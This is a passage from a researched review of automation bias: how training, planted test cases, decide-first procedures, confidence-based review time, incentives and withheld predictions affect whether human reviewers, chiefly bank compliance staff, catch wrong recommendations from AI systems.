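Neither group of physicians did as well as the language model alone. The model scored 11.5 points above the trained physicians who were using it. In the 2024 trial, it scored 16 points above the physicians without AI, which puts it about 14 points above those who had it. The gap was therefore nearly as large for the trained physicians. Part of it may come from the scoring, which can favour a model that writes out every possible diagnosis and next step. Even so, the trials provide no evidence that training stopped physicians from passing over good advice, and a compliance course that dealt only with over-reliance would not address that problem.

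### West Point cadets and the public

Cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, learn about AI as part of a longer education in making high-stakes decisions. *What is Human in Judgment?* compares 236 cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education.

Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to judge whether it was friendly or enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. For most of the aircraft, they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The main comparison covers the easier aircraft, where participants could see everything they needed to check the advice.

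Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was correct. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

The study also reports that cadets were no better than the public at accepting correct advice, rejecting it in 44.4% of trials compared with the public's 45.1%. If this is right, their education reduced one error but not the other. But these figures may be unreliable, because the cadets' total seems too high. The study counts 516 trials in which the AI contradicted a cadet's first answer. With five easier aircraft each, and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, 236 cadets should have produced only about 524 trials with AI advice, including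 those in which the AI agreed with them.

The totals therefore seem to include trials on which the AI and the cadet agreed. In the study, advice counts as followed only when a participant switches answers, so a cadet who was right, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice. Since about half of the advice was correct and few people switched, both groups' rates would fall below 50% however they felt about algorithms. If so, the similar rates are not evidence that cadets and the public are equally averse to AI.

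The cadets' lower rate of following wrong advice is better supported, but there are many possible reasons for it. Cadets were right in 77% of the practice rounds and the public in 52%, on a task where guessing would give 50%. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The difference between the groups remained after adjustment for practice scores, although five rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more common. Only 28% of the cadets were women, compared with 57% of the public. West Point also selects its students, and the 236 cadets were the 45% of those invited who completed the survey.

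The researchers acknowledge that they cannot prove that training had an effect. They scored each participant's knowledge, familiarity and experience of AI, but this score did not predict who followed wrong advice once they had allowed for the other differences between participants. General knowledge of AI was therefore probably not what protected the cadets, which counts against the simplest explanation of how training might have helped.

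Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when they were told testing was still under way. The public changed theirs about equally often in both conditions. The cadets' sensitivity to testing brought no benefit in the experiment, because the researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, regardless of what they had said about testing. At work, however, a reviewer ought to give more weight to a model that the bank has validated than to one on trial, provided that somebody tells the reviewer which is which.

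### Training that reduced other biases

The best evidence that a short course can reduce bias comes from research in fields other than automation. Morewedge and colleagues tested two kinds of one-off training on biases that matter in intelligence analysis in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015). Some participants watched a video that explained the biases, and others played a computer game that gave them practice and personal feedback on how biased their decisions had been. One experiment covered confirmation bias, the bias blind spot and the tendency to explain people's behaviour by their character when circumstances explain it better. Another covered anchoring, judging by resemblance, and assuming that other people think as we do.

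The game reduced measured bias by at least 32% immediately after the training and by at least 24% two months or more later. The video reduced it by at least 19% both times. Adding feedback and practice to explanation therefore seems to reduce bias further, though a game also differs from a video in other ways, such as how closely people pay attention.

These results contradict the claim that people cannot learn to be less biased, but they are only indirect evidence about supervisors working through a compliance queue. Automation bias was not among the six biases. The participants also took tests of biases they had just learned about, which is much easier than recognising one during ordinary work.

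Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) dealt with the second problem in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*. They gave 290 graduate students a single training session that had reduced confirmation bias in the laboratory. The students also worked on a business case modelled on the decision to launch the Space Shuttle Challenger, without being told that it was connected to the training. The timetable determined whether they trained before or after the case. Those who trained first were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution, which fitted the initial hypothesis.

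This is the most useful result for an employer because the students applied the lesson without a reminder. However, everyone faced the same decision, in which caution was the right answer, so training that merely made people more cautious would have produced the same improvement. The students' written reasons are some evidence against this explanation, since they suggest that trained students argued less one-sidedly for the initial hypothesis. Adding a second case in which the bold choice was correct would have made the test stronger.

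Who trained first also depended on the timetable, not on a random draw. If keener students tended to sign up for earlier sessions, their keenness could explain part of the difference.

### Teaching auditors to look for other explanations

Advice to "be sceptical" does not include steps for reviewing a file. In *Training Auditors to Perform Analytical Procedures Using Metacognitive Skills*, Plumlee, Rixom and Rosman (2015) describe teaching auditors a procedure for explaining an unusual pattern in a client's figures. Metacognition means thinking about one's own thinking. The auditors learned to generate many possible explanations without judging them, then eliminate those that did not fit the facts. Auditors who learned both steps were more likely than those without the training to think of the correct explanation and to settle on it.

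The task had a correct answer, so the experiment measured whether auditors got better at finding it, not just whether they became more suspicious. This makes it more informative than most studies of scepticism. However, the auditors had no advice from an AI system, and those who have already read a model's explanation may find it harder to think of other explanations.

The same two steps would suit a reviewer who receives an alert about a large cash deposit. The reviewer would list several explanations, such as a house sale, an inheritance, undeclared business income and laundering, and then ask which document would distinguish between them. The house sale contract is worth looking for whatever the alert's score. The list should always include the possibility that the model has misread the data, which reviewers can assess better if they know how models fail. At 20 minutes an alert, a bank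 would probably have time for this only with cases near the threshold, or with a sample that supervisors re-examine.

### Finding out whether a course works

A bank can seldom send everyone on a course in the same week, so it can copy the timetable design of Sellier and colleagues. If it draws lots to decide who goes first, it can compare trained and untrained reviewers on planted cases before the second group takes the course. The reviewers should know that the bank uses planted cases but not which ones, so that opening one does not remind them of the course.

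Testing whether a course works takes more reviewers than most training departments would expect. Suppose that untrained reviewers follow 30% of the model's wrong recommendations and that the course reduces this by 29%, to about 21%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the bank would need about 390 decisions on wrong recommendations from each group, trained and untrained. At ten such decisions per reviewer, each group needs at least 39 reviewers, and more if some reviewers are consistently better than others. A bank with 15 reviewers cannot evaluate a course on its own, but several banks that use the same system could pool their results.

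If the bank planted errors as rarely as they occur in the invented queue, in one of every 153 recommended closures, it would need nearly 60,000 cases per group. It therefore has to plant many more errors than reviewers would normally meet, which makes reviewers more watchful. The comparison between trained and untrained reviewers remains fair because both groups see the same mix. But a course that works when a third of the recommendations are wrong may do less once errors become rare again. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, a randomised trial of nudges (small changes in how a choice is presented) meant to reduce automation bias in physicians who diagnose with a language model.

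## Practising on cases where the system fails

In the invented queue, one recommended closure in 153 is wrong, so a reviewer would have to check about 3,060 to see 20 wrong ones. At 20 minutes each, that would take 170 shifts, and nobody would tell the reviewer which 20 were wrong. A trainer can fit 20 such errors into a few days by planting them among the practice cases. Trainees work through the cases with the system's recommendations in front of them, as they would at their desks. After each decision, the trainer gives the right answer and shows which document should have settled the case.

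### Why a failure might teach more than a warning

A warning can raise a reviewer's expectation of finding an error (the "expectancy" term in the formula for looking), but every correct recommendation afterwards lowers it again. An error that the reviewer has personally missed is harder to dismiss than a warning. The reviewer also learns from it what a failure looks like and where in the file the contrary evidence was.

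Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe two feedback loops. In the first, users gradually check the advice less while it is correct. In the second, a failure reduces their trust and they resume checking. The researchers expected the second loop to be much stronger, because earlier studies had found that a single failure can sharply reduce trust.

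The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that "simple practice" does not overcome complacency. That conclusion does not rule out practising on failures, which differs from spending more hours with a system that always works. Those extra hours would only strengthen the first loop.

### Missed alarms in a simulated spacecraft

Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested the idea on a simulator called AutoCAMS, in which software keeps the oxygen, pressure and temperature of a spacecraft cabin within limits. When a part fails, an automated aid raises an alarm, identifies the fault and suggests a repair. Operators can check the diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. They also have two smaller tasks to do at the same time. The alarm corresponds roughly to an alert in a bank, the diagnosis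 to the model's recommendation, and the clicks to opening documents.

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey report a 2008 experiment with 24 engineering students, one of whom they excluded for not following instructions. The students first spent four hours learning to find faults without the diagnostic aid. On another day they trained with it, and all were told that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults in training. These students had to record every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how many they had detected. For the other half, the aid worked perfectly.

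Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, failed to raise an alarm for the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last.

| Measure | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm showed | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
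| Missed the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The drop from 80% to 18% is large, but the groups were small (eight of ten students and two of 11). By the second missed alarm, the students who had received only a warning had nearly caught up. Experiencing the first failure in the live run had apparently taught them what the others had learned in training. A bank cannot count on its reviewers learning this way, because they seldom find out what they missed.

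Experiencing missed alarms did not make students better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. The comparison of commission errors is weaker evidence than it looks, because both groups had experienced two missed alarms before the wrong diagnosis. But the groups had also checked diagnoses equally often during the first nine faults, opening about 60% of the relevant readings. Most students caught the second missed alarm, yet 74% of all the students accepted the wrong diagnosis of the next fault.

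Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on the simulator that found the reverse pattern. Trainees who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had received only a warning. They did not look at the system more often while no alarm was showing, though this result came from an exploratory analysis.

Bahner and colleagues therefore recommend that training include failures of each automated function. They also consider it desirable that the effect is narrow, because people can then distrust one function without distrusting the whole system. A reviewer who learns that a model misreads invoices, for example, has no reason to doubt how it matches names. The drawback for trainers is that practice on wrong recommendations cannot replace practice on missing alerts.

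### A first failure and a second

The Berlin group next tested whether seeing the aid make one wrong diagnosis helps people catch a later one. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey first reported the experiment in a 2010 conference paper, *Misuse of automation*, and the 2012 article gives a fuller account. The 88 engineering students who took part had to pass a 45-minute test of finding faults by hand. The researchers told all of them that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should always check a diagnosis before confirming it. For half of them, the first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a wrong one.

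Nine of the 44 students who had never seen the aid fail (20%) followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with two of the 44 who had (5%). An exact test on these counts gives p = 0.049, just under the usual 0.05 limit for statistical significance, and one more error in the second group would have pushed it over.

The students' checking supports the result. In the two groups with 20 correct diagnoses, those who had met an early failure opened 97% of the readings they needed, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. Their trust in the aid recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses, but they went on checking just as thoroughly. Someone relying on a trust questionnaire would have wrongly concluded that the early failure no longer affected them.

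Another possible explanation is that students in a laboratory may conclude from one wrong diagnosis that the experimenters have planted more. But in a bank that plants cases, the same suspicion would be correct and would be part of how the method works.

The experiment also showed that students could open every reading they needed and still miss the error, a problem that more checking will not solve. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had, but when questioned after the simulation stopped, four could not correctly recall what the readings showed. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". In the first experiment in their article, with 56 students, 11 of the 18 who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened everything necessary. Students who caught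 the error had slowed down sharply at the readings that contradicted the diagnosis, while those who missed it had not slowed down.

A log of the documents a reviewer opened can make an inattentive review look thorough. A trainer can follow the Berlin questionnaire and ask reviewers, right after a planted case, what business the customer had declared or who had issued the invoice. A reviewer who opened the document but cannot answer needs different help from one who never opened it.

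All this evidence comes from students who worked with an aid for a few hours. In the simulator, two to four readings could confirm or refute most diagnoses, whereas a compliance file may stay ambiguous after a reviewer has read every page. The share of people who followed a wrong diagnosis ranged from about 20% to 75% across the Berlin experiments, so a bank should not expect the same improvement from its own course. The finding most likely to carry over is that, among groups given the same warning, experiencing a failure changed how people checked.

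### A set of compliance cases

The suggested set below includes cases for four kinds of system failure. It also includes cases where a correct flag looks odd, to test whether reviewers will act when the system is right. Each planted case is paired with one that looks much the same but has the opposite answer.

| Kind of case | Planted case | Partner with the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious account with no flag | In a sample of accounts without alerts, one passes on money from many unrelated senders | An account with as many senders belongs to a sports club that collects subscriptions |
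| Wrong recommendation to close | The file contains an invoice for goods that the customer does not trade in | The invoice fits the customer's business |
| Wrong recommendation to escalate | A contract in a separate folder shows that a large cash deposit came from the sale of a car | The sale price in the contract is a tenth of the deposit |
| Control that silently stopped working | Screening logs show "completed" every night with no matches, but the software has loaded only part of the sanctions list | The same logs, with the full list loaded |
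| Correct flag that looks odd | The model flags a pensioner's small, regular payments, which turn out to go to an account that collects money for a fraudster | The model flags similar payments, which turn out to be a grandchild's rent |

With the partner cases included, a trainee cannot pass the course just by being suspicious, and the trainer can calculate both a hit rate and a false alarm rate for each kind of case.

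The exercises on unflagged accounts and broken controls are for line supervisors, auditors and examiners, because reviewers who receive only alerts never see either. The trainer should give these trainees tasks from their own work, such as testing a sample of accounts without alerts or deciding whether a month of screening logs is good evidence that the control works.

The best material is errors from the bank's own systems, such as closed alerts that later proved suspicious and errors that the model's testers recorded. If a trainer invents every error, trainees will learn to find only the errors the trainer thought of. Each kind of error also needs several versions with different surface details, or trainees will remember the sports club and miss the principle. Four planted cases of each kind, with their partners, make 40 cases. At 20 minutes each, they would take about 13 hours, and the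 exercises on controls would probably take longer.

This set follows from the simulator experiments and the errors described earlier. A bank that adopts it should treat the first course as a trial.

### Planted threats at airport checkpoints

Airport security has long planted test cases in live work. Software called threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When a screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag's X-ray image again without it. The planted items measure screeners' performance and keep threats from becoming so rare that screeners stop finding them.

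*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw at one European airport over four years. It compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more planted items also did better in the covert tests. Those with a hit rate one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing.

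The planted images therefore measured a skill that mattered at the checkpoint, but they were easier to detect than real threats. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests, a lower rate than they achieved on planted images. A bank whose reviewers catch 90% of planted laundering cases should likewise expect them to catch a smaller share of real ones.

This study could not show whether planting images improves detection, because it had no group of screeners who worked without them. The hit rate rose over the four years. Buser and colleagues suggest that experience, training or better staff selection may explain the rise, but so may familiarity with the images. The airport used two libraries of about 1,000 images and replaced at least 10% of them each year, so screeners could have seen the same item many times.

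The airport data also contain no usable false alarm rate. The system planted only threats, and screeners rejected many ordinary bags for other reasons, such as oversized bottles. A screener could therefore have scored better by flagging bags more readily. In a compliance queue, an organisation could measure false alarms by planting harmless counterparts along with the suspicious cases.

A planted alert is much harder to make than a planted X-ray image because it needs a customer with an established background, an account history and documents that agree with each other. It can also do damage, so the customer must be fictitious, and the software must stop the case before anyone files a report to the authorities, freezes an account or phones a member of the public.

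Reviewers may learn to recognise planted cases. Buser and colleagues cite a survey at another airport in which screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. Before using its planted cases, a bank could mix them with real ones and ask a few experienced reviewers to pick out the fakes. If they do clearly better than chance, scores on those cases will partly reflect skill at spotting tests. Planting harmless cases also helps, because a reviewer who recognises a test still does not know whether the case is harmless.

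Immediate feedback may lead screeners to assume that a bag is safe once they learn that it contains no planted item. A bank can avoid the equivalent mistake by revealing its planted cases at the end of the week, when the reviewers' decisions are final. Reviewers would get feedback later, but while deciding they could not treat the lack of a planted-case notice as a sign that a case is harmless.

### How many cases a test needs

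Catching all 20 wrong closures in a course does not prove that a reviewer rarely misses one. If the reviewer's true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all 20 is (1 − m)²⁰, which is about 5% when m is 14%. At the usual 95% confidence level, a perfect score therefore cannot rule out a true miss rate of up to 14%.

To show with 95% confidence that their miss rate is below 5%, a reviewer has to catch 59 planted errors without a miss, because someone who misses 5% of errors would have just under a 5% chance of doing so (0.95⁵⁹). If the test allows one miss, it needs 93 errors. A good reviewer who misses 2% of wrong closures would have about a 30% chance of catching all 59, so a bank that made passing the 59-error test a condition of employment would fail most such reviewers.

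Testing one person on 59 planted cases of each of the five kinds would take 295 cases, or about 98 hours, before adding any partners. Testing a team is more realistic. If 15 reviewers each receive four different wrong closures and catch all 60, the bank has good evidence that the team's average miss rate on such cases is below 5%, but little evidence about any one reviewer's miss rate.

Ranking reviewers is a different problem. Buser and colleagues use reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. A reliability of 1 means that chance plays no part, and a reliability of 0 means that the scores are pure chance. The Spearman–Brown formula predicts how reliability changes when a test becomes k times as long:

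new reliability = k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Here r is the reliability of the original test. The formula fitted the airport data well. About 100 planted images gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. A test of 20 images is a fifth as long, so k is 0.2 and the reliability falls to about 0.32. If compliance cases behave like the airport images, about two-thirds of the variation in reviewers' scores on 20 cases would be due to chance.

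Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining. Reaching that level took 159 images in the first half-year and 324 in the last. More were needed because the average hit rate had risen above 90%, which left little room for screeners' scores to differ. A bank would have the same problem if its planted cases were too easy.

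The average screener saw 345 planted images in half a year. If 2.9% of alerts were planted, as at the airport, a compliance reviewer who handles 18 alerts a shift would see about one planted case every two shifts. Reaching the 100 cases needed for a rough ranking would take about 190 shifts, which is most of a working year. Planted cases are therefore more useful for finding out which kinds of error a team misses than for deciding who gets a bonus.

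### Errors that are too frequent

When errors are far more common in a course than at work, trainees may learn to recognise them but also come to overestimate how often they will see them on the job.

The second lesson can lead to wrong decisions. Suppose that a third of the recommended closures in a course are wrong, and that a file contains a mildly unusual payment, of a kind three times as common in suspicious cases as in harmless ones. In the course, the payment raises the odds that the closure is wrong from 1:2 to 3:2, a probability of 60%, so the trainee is right to escalate. At work, where one recommended closure in 153 is wrong, the same payment raises the probability to only about 2%. If a missed case does as much harm as 30 needless escalations, a reviewer should escalate only when the probability is above roughly 3%, and so should close this alert.

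A trainer can at least tell trainees both frequencies and work through this calculation with them. The course could also end with a run of ordinary cases in which nearly every recommendation is correct. The trainer would count how many harmless alerts the trainees escalate and compare that with a similar run from before the course. If the number has jumped, the course has made them too suspicious, and they need more practice with errors at their real frequency before they return to work. The run will contain too few errors to show whether trainees catch them.

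### How long the lesson lasts

In the second Berlin experiment, a single early failure kept students' checking high through two hours and 20 correct diagnoses. Of the students who had met an early failure, two of 22 followed the second wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones, and none of 22 did so after five. Two errors are too few to show whether the effect of the early failure was weakening. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that in real workplaces these effects develop over months and years.

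A reviewer in the invented queue sees an average of 153 recommended closures for each wrong one, more than seven times the longest run of correct diagnoses in the experiment. Planting cases with wrong recommendations in live work could remind reviewers, between real errors, that the system can fail. One planted case in every 20 would match the run tested in the experiment and take up 5% of reviewing time.

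The effect of a failure is limited to its kind, however, so the reminders would have to rotate. Three of the five kinds of case can arrive in an alert queue: wrong closures, wrong escalations and correct flags that look odd. If a bank planted one case in 20 and divided the planted cases equally among these kinds, a reviewer would see each kind only once in 60 cases, and less often if the harmless partners took some of those places. To find out whether that is enough, a bank could randomly assign reviewers to more or fewer planted cases after the same course, then give everyone the same test three months later.

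## Review procedures that require independent checking

Planted cases can remind a reviewer that the system sometimes fails, but most alerts arrive without a reminder. A change to the review procedure can cover every alert, even when the reviewer has forgotten the training. Psychologists use the term cognitive forcing for procedural steps that interrupt a quick judgment at the moment of decision, such as a checklist, a pause or a requirement to rule out another explanation.

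### Deciding before seeing the answer

In a decide-first procedure, the reviewer reads the file and records a provisional decision before the software shows the model's recommendation. The reviewer then keeps or changes the decision. Forming a view first is meant to counter automation bias and anchoring.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three forcing designs on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the photographs. One design asked participants to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and a third showed it only if they clicked for it. For comparison, some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, and others had no AI.

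| Measure | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all photographs | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs reduced over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but people using them still did much worse than people without AI on photographs where the AI was wrong. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deciding first over a simple delay.

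Forcing also brought no significant gain overall. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on photographs where the AI was right. If the same changes occurred among the 765 alerts that the model recommends closing in the invented queue, reviewers would catch about one more of the five suspicious alerts and needlessly escalate about 38 more harmless ones. If a missed case does as much harm as 30 needless escalations, the bank would be slightly worse off. Percentages from a task about carbohydrates will not carry over to a bank, so a bank should do this calculation with its own figures before it forces reviewers to think harder about every alert.

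Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, but they did not trust or like them significantly less than seeing the suggestion immediately. The claim of a trade-off rests mainly on correlations showing that people who liked and trusted their system did worse when the AI was wrong. A bank should therefore not assume that its staff will hate a decide-first screen.

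Forcing may help some staff more than others. With forcing, people who enjoy mental effort got both the ingredient and the substitute right 11% of the time when the AI was wrong, up from 2%. Among those who enjoy it less, the rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance. Both groups gained about equally on the ingredient alone.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether it matters if a physician or an AI gives an opinion first. They had 43 US physicians diagnose written cases before seeing the analysis of a customised GPT-4, while 27 saw the analysis first. Those who decided first scored 82% and those who saw the AI first scored 85%, compared with 75% for physicians using conventional resources alone. The three-point difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps,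 physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher than those who decided first, a statistically significant difference.

This result counts against deciding first as a way to raise average scores. But the AI alone scored 87%, so following it usually helped, and the trial was not designed to test how physicians respond to wrong advice. Deciding first also let Everett and colleagues record what the AI changed, which the other order could not. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after physicians saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

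In the trial's decide-first group, the AI received the physician's answer along with the case, a problem that the designers of a bank's system could easily miss. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of decide-first cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A bank that uses a language model should make the software store the model's recommendation before the reviewer types anything, because the model may otherwise repeat the reviewer's answer.

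Deciding first added 57 seconds to cases that otherwise took about ten and a half minutes, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and was statistically significant. Proportional increases would add two to three minutes to an alert that takes 20 minutes to review.

Those figures assume that reviewers already read the whole file. If they now close recommended alerts at a glance, the procedure also adds the reading they have been skipping, which would take 255 hours for the 765 recommended closures. A bank could use the procedure for every alert near the threshold and for a random sample of the rest.

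### More time where the model is unsure

Another approach is to give reviewers more time on cases where the model is most likely to be wrong. Anchoring may persist partly because adjusting away from an initial number takes effort and people stop once they reach a plausible answer. Software can sort the queue by the model's confidence and set a minimum review time for cases where its confidence is low.

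*Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiments on predicting students' results that Collins later criticised. In the first experiment, 47 people had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each prediction and could not move on early. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions. Participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the other 28 predictions around 10% of the time, however long they had.

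Extra time therefore helped people reject errors they could recognise without making them doubt every prediction, but it did little to help with errors they could not. Seven of the other 28 predictions were also wrong, and participants must have accepted most of them.

The second experiment, with 479 people, gave some participants 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and ten when it was high. On predictions where the AI had low confidence and was wrong, participants given only this schedule answered 37.5% correctly, about the same as when everyone had equal time. Accuracy on these predictions rose to 43.8% when participants also saw a label stating whether the AI's confidence was low or high. People without AI got 61.8% of the same predictions right. Overall accuracy was between 61% and 62% in every group.

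No group saw the label without the adjusted schedule, so the label may account for most of the effect. Without the label, participants also disagreed more often with the AI's confident predictions. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that spending so long on the AI's weakest predictions made participants underrate the AI.

Their model of the problem explains why extra time should go to uncertain cases:

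share of correct decisions = a × p + (1 − b) × (1 − p)

Suppose extra time lowers the share of the AI's wrong advice that people accept by 19 percentage points, as in the first experiment, and the share of its correct advice that they accept by two. Their accuracy then rises by 6.4 points where the AI is right 60% of the time, but falls by 1.8 points where it is right 99% of the time.

A reviewer who handles 18 alerts in a six-hour shift could spend 40 minutes on each of the six least certain and ten on each of the other 12, which takes the same total time as spending 20 minutes on every alert. However, a model can be wrong even when its confidence is high, and those errors would get the shortest review. A random sample of high-confidence alerts should therefore get 40 minutes too.

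### Making the check cheaper

People may accept wrong advice because checking it takes almost as much work as doing the task themselves. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea in five studies with 731 online participants. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze as an explanation. When the AI was wrong, this path crossed a wall.

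The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in large mazes, which are tedious to solve by eye, but not measurably in small or medium ones. The same path written out as directions ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation, since participants had to trace it themselves. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people who saw that version followed a wrong suggestion.

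The fraud analysts in the study by Amarasinghe and colleagues gained little from explanations, partly because a list of the features that raised a score gives an analyst nothing to compare with the file. An explanation would be useful to compliance reviewers if they could check it against the file and find it wrong. If a model recommends closing an alert because a payment matches the customer's trade, the screen could show the invoice beside the customer's declared business. Reviewers could compare the two in seconds, whereas finding both documents in an archive might take several minutes.

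This method suits mazes unusually well because crossing a wall is always an obvious error, whereas a transaction can match every document and still be criminal. The blue path also required software that had already identified the AI's errors. If a bank's software could do that as reliably, the bank should correct the recommendation instead of marking it with colour. Making checks easier is therefore most promising for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a mismatched name, and it leaves the reviewer more time for questions of judgment.

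### Answering for the decision

Accountability is supposed to counter complacency by making reviewers expect to defend their decisions. A supervisor could re-examine one in every 20 alerts, chosen at random from all alerts, including closed ones, and ask the reviewer to explain the evidence. If each re-examination takes 20 minutes, this adds an average of one minute per alert, plus the time for the conversation.

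There is little direct evidence for this, and most of it concerns financial incentives. In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then showed them an AI's opinion and let them change their answers. Some participants expected fixed pay, while others expected to lose part of a bonus for each mistake, $0.80 on half of the reviews and $0.10 on the rest.

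Participants who were initially wrong switched to correct advice more often with $0.80 at stake than with fixed pay, while those who were initially right switched to wrong advice more often with $0.10 at stake. Both effects were tiny. Accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with penalties, about the same as guessing. When the AI also gave explanations, the higher stakes no longer made a significant difference.

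Haduong and Smith's results do not support their broad conclusion that pressure improves AI-assisted decisions. The researchers rejected about 75% of submissions, mostly for inattention or for using AI to answer questions, so the remaining participants may be unusual. The task itself may be the main limitation, because pressure can make people try harder but cannot make them recognise a fake review if they do not know what one looks like.

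Participants in the maze studies could find the answer with effort, and they followed wrong suggestions less often when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to only the most accurate 10%, and it failed. Together, these results suggest that incentives work when people can check the answer and can expect to gain from checking.

Accountability in a bank also involves reputation and blame, which small payments do not reproduce. Haduong and Smith cite a survey in which managers under pressure of responsibility said they relied on algorithms less appropriately. If supervisors hold reviewers to account only for bad outcomes, reviewers may find it safest to follow the model and blame it later. Whoever re-examines a case should instead check whether the reviewer opened the right documents and drew a reasonable conclusion from them.

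### Withholding doubtful advice

If wrong advice does more harm than no advice, a system could withhold advice that is likely to be wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* with 259 clinicians who treat patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and clinicians decided separately whether to treat each condition.

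All clinicians first worked on three cases without AI, then on six with AI predictions. Half of those six included at least one prediction likely to mislead. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, a message that the model "defers to you" replaced the doubtful predictions. Clinicians in this group had to confirm beforehand that the message expressed no opinion about the patient. The table covers only the conditions with doubtful predictions.

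| Measure | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Doubtful advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Untreated when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treated when treatment was not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the advice removed nearly all of the increase in unnecessary treatment, but clinicians missed as many conditions as they did when shown wrong advice. They may have taken the message to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. They may also have focused on the conditions that the AI still mentioned. Missed conditions rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used such tools and by only two among those who had. Jabbour and colleagues treat that comparison as exploratory, and the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession.

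A compliance screen that scores a customer for several risks could cause the same error. If it shows low scores for sanctions and structuring but no score for false invoicing, the reviewer may take the blank as a sign that the risk is low. The software could keep the alert open until the reviewer records a separate decision, with evidence, on each risk whose score was withheld. The experiment did not test this remedy, so a bank should use planted cases to check whether it reduces the number of cases reviewers miss.

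The results may also overstate how well the method works. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and hid every wrong one. A bank's software would have to estimate which scores were wrong, and would leave some of them on the screen.

### A traffic light for each recommendation

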